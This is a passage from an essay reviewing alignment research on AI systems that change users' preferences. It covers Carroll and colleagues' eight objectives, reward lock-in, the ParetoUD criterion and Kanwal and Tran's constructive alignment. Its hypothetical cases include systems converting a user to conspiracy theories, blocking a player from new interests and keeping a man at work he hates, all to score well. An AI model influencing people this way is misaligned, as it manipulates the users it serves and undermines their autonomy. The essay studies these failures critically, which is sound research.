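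The final objective resembles ordinary RLHF, in which people judge a reply after they have read it. The objective favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob judges the step that converted him. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", gentle measures that institutions use to steer people's choices. They count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and suggested that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say the requirement in ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") generalises his test to plans with many steps.

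### Locking preferences in, or driving them out

If a system scores everything by a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by giving them new ones, but it may act to preserve the initial ones even after the person rejects them. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. It will show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he happens to return to his natural state and objects, the system will convert him again, because it still scores by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on fresh feedback may not help, because as long as Bob remains a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

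Lock-in can also stop people from discovering new interests. In the Overcooked kitchen, suppose the player likes only carrying plates. He wanders into a far corner and notices that he could drop an onion into a pot on his way back. This would help the team's score, but it would also make him start to like onions, and he would then carry fewer plates. A robot that serves his original preferences therefore has a reason to block him before he picks up the onion.

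The same objective can also destroy the preference it is supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial preferences makes him a poet. Writing poetry changes his preferences, and he now scores every step at −10, but the assistant keeps him at it because his initial preferences favour it and his new ones don't count.

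The final objective produces an odder plan, in which the assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. This presumably lets him drift back to being an ambitious man who writes no poetry but approves of his years as a poet.

### Testing the eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples support the claim about unwanted influence better than the one about caution. The table shows the best policy under each objective except the privileged one, whose best policy depends on the choice of θ*. Bob starts in his natural state, the news reader starts out trusting the service, and Diana, who has the AI personal trainer, starts out tired.

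| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Conspiracy theories | Left alone | News, with clickbait at the last step | Nudged |
| Final | Conspiracy theories | Made a poet until the last step | News | Nudged |
| Initial | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait | Left alone |
| Natural-shift | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait | Left alone |
| Constrained | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |
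| Myopic | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait, then news | Left alone |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | News | Left alone |

The paper rates each result but accepts that readers may disagree. It considers it undesirable to convert Bob or to make Derek a poet, so every objective in the table except the constrained one and ParetoUD fails at least once. The privileged objective does well on these cases if the designers choose the right judge, such as the natural Bob or the Derek who has tried poetry. The paper accepts that nothing is wrong with the objective in that case and that the difficulty is choosing the judge.

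Carroll and colleagues rate leaving Diana on the couch as roughly acceptable, and find it hard to say whether nudging her would be good. By their ratings, then, inaction does no harm in any of these four examples. The complaint that the constrained objective and ParetoUD would have a system leave nearly everybody alone therefore has to rest on other cases, such as therapy, where a chatbot that never changed anyone would be useless.

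ParetoUD is also less cautious than it looks. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His score for his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still misses his target. ParetoUD still selects this plan. The version of him who aims for three is anxious whichever plan he judges, so his anxiety doesn't count against the plan that caused it. Carroll and colleagues say ParetoUD guarantees "no harm to any 'self'", but this guarantee doesn't cover the harm of being made more anxious.

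ParetoUD can also reject a policy because of preferences that a person may never have, since it counts all the preferences that some policy could produce. If the trainer could make Diana despise exercise, it could nudge her only in ways she would approve of if she despised exercise, even if she never does.

Other objectives are possible. Pettigrew has proposed a weighted average of the judgments of a person's different selves. Tired Diana gives 10 to a step in which the trainer leaves her alone and −100 to a nudge, while energetic Diana gives −100 and 100. If tired Diana's judgment has weight w and energetic Diana's has weight 1 − w, the trainer should nudge her when

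−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10w − 100(1 − w)

which holds if w is below about 65%. Since Bob's example has the same mathematical structure, any fixed weight that gets Diana off the couch also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no objective can lead a system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone if the objective depends only on the scores and on how actions change people. The model omits what makes the two cases different, for instance that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model is incomplete, but expect that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people and include it.

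### What rests on the examples and on doing nothing

Most of these examples have at most three states of the world and three states of mind. They are enough to prove that an objective can fail, which is all the paper claims, but eight failures do not prove that a ninth objective would fail too. The paper also assumes that the system knows everyone's reward functions and how they change. It argues, reasonably, that this assumption strengthens its conclusion, because the choice between Bob's two judgments remains even when the system knows both perfectly.

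Their assumption about inaction matters more. The natural-shift objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. In the news reader's case, that baseline is ordinary news. If the site had always served clickbait and the designers took that as the baseline instead, the constrained objective would *require* the system to disillusion the reader, because she would have become disillusioned under the baseline. ParetoUD would also require clickbait, because the reader who still trusts the service scores clickbait above news at every step, so she would judge any plan that included news worse than the baseline.

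A baseline of inaction also favours whatever influenced the person before the system arrived. If a smoker would have kept craving cigarettes without the system, the constrained objective forbids the system from helping her lose the craving. But the craving may come partly from advertising, which nobody had to show was unambiguously desirable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding difficult moral judgments in this way risks privileging inaction.

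### Influence that people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that some preferences call for deliberate influence. Schools try to teach children fairness, self-control and tolerance. Public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. In medicine, accounts of informed consent distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars, who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work or how much risk they accept, so we can't take these preferences at face value.

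Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A maths tutor, for example, can help her pupils by making them more interested in maths.

This is a good argument against banning all influence, but it does not justify any particular influence. Somebody has to decide which preferences are distorted, and critics of nudging have long complained that such decisions can be paternalistic. What the person agreed to also matters. A patient who sees a therapist about her fear of flying has asked for help in changing, while a viewer who opens a video app has not asked it to replace her love of gardening.

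### Preferences about one's own preferences

The patient wants to avoid planes and also wishes she didn't. Her wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. Kanwal and Tran credit a 2022 paper by Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and others with introducing meta-preferences to this debate.

The DR-MDP can express people's preferences about how their own preferences change only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a reward function can also score the change from one reward function to another. Natural Bob could then give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Tired Diana might give a high score to becoming someone who enjoys exercise, even though she hates being nudged. These scores would distinguish the two cases, which the original scores cannot do.

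Meta-preferences can change too, and then it is unclear which ones should count. The economist David George replied that most changes affect only ordinary preferences. He argued that even when meta-preferences also change, we can still judge whether the person is better off, as long as the two kinds of preference don't change together. Bob's might well change together, since converts are often glad to have converted. The designers could record everyone's meta-preferences before the system starts and keep using those, but this would bring back lock-in, because the system would then prevent people from changing their minds about who they want to be.

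### Legitimate changes of value

Another approach is to ask how a change came about. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues cite her work on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate, and they designed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to do so.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations with Claude, gives labellers criteria for distinguishing distorted values from values that a user has genuinely refined. Signs of distortion include a user later describing feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI system's moral framing wholesale and later rejecting it. A new position that fits the user's deeper commitments counts as legitimate development. Labellers must not count a change as distortion if the evidence that the AI system caused it is unclear.

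These criteria help to avoid false accusations, but they rely heavily on evidence of regret in the conversation, such as a user saying they regret having deferred to a chatbot. Bob is delighted with his new beliefs, so his conversation contains no such evidence. The criteria will therefore tend to miss the most successful manipulation, and counts of manipulation based on them are better read as a lower limit.

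People may not notice or regret a change in their values even when it lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that used a persuasive chatbot to try to make some participants' moral judgments stricter and others' more lenient. The changes persisted for 14 days. This is more direct evidence of lasting change in real people's values than the studies of flattery provide, although this chatbot's purpose was to persuade. The experiment can't show which group ended up with better values.

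### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a proposal they call constructive alignment. They hold that AI systems inevitably influence what people come to want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system then tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

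| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must stay close enough to where they would have been under a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors on matters that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow |
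| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open |

The constraints cover beliefs as well as scores, so they can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would increase Bob's factual errors, so epistemic integrity rules them out no matter how much he later enjoys them. A nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana.

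The gardening viewer gets less protection from this constraint, because true crime may change her tastes without giving her a single false belief. By the end of the year she may also endorse the change. Much then depends on bounded influence. If π is the system's policy, π₀ the baseline policy and d a measure of distance between preferences, the amount of influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

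Kanwal and Tran limit both the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period and its size at each step:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Suppose we measure the viewer's taste for true crime from 0 to 1, and under the baseline it would stay at 0.2. A plan that moves it to 0.3 for the whole year has a total influence of 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. A plan that moves it to 0.9 for thirty days and then lets it return to 0.2 has a total of 30 × 0.7 = 21. The limit on each step could rule out the second plan. But over a long enough period, the total influence of any lasting change will exceed a fixed budget, B, even if the viewer is glad of the change.

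The formula has two further problems. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to control how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline. A system could move them by the full limit on the first day. The formula also compares averages. Suppose the viewer's taste would stay at 0.5, and a policy is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.9. Her expected taste is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, although the policy is certain to change her taste by 0.4. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this change, because it compares whole distributions. Designers could fix both problems by limiting the change from one step to the next and by comparing distributions.

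Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be best compared with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, so that the system could influence pupils as much as a good teacher does. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, but their own measure would also count against curing an addiction if the baseline were continued addiction.

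Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch, and they have not tested it on people. They do not say how to measure the layers, how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, and each of these choices involves a moral judgment. They call the five constraints meta-preferences, but the designers set them, so a user might not share them. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A weather app would need little scrutiny, while a chatbot that someone confides in every day for years would need a great deal.
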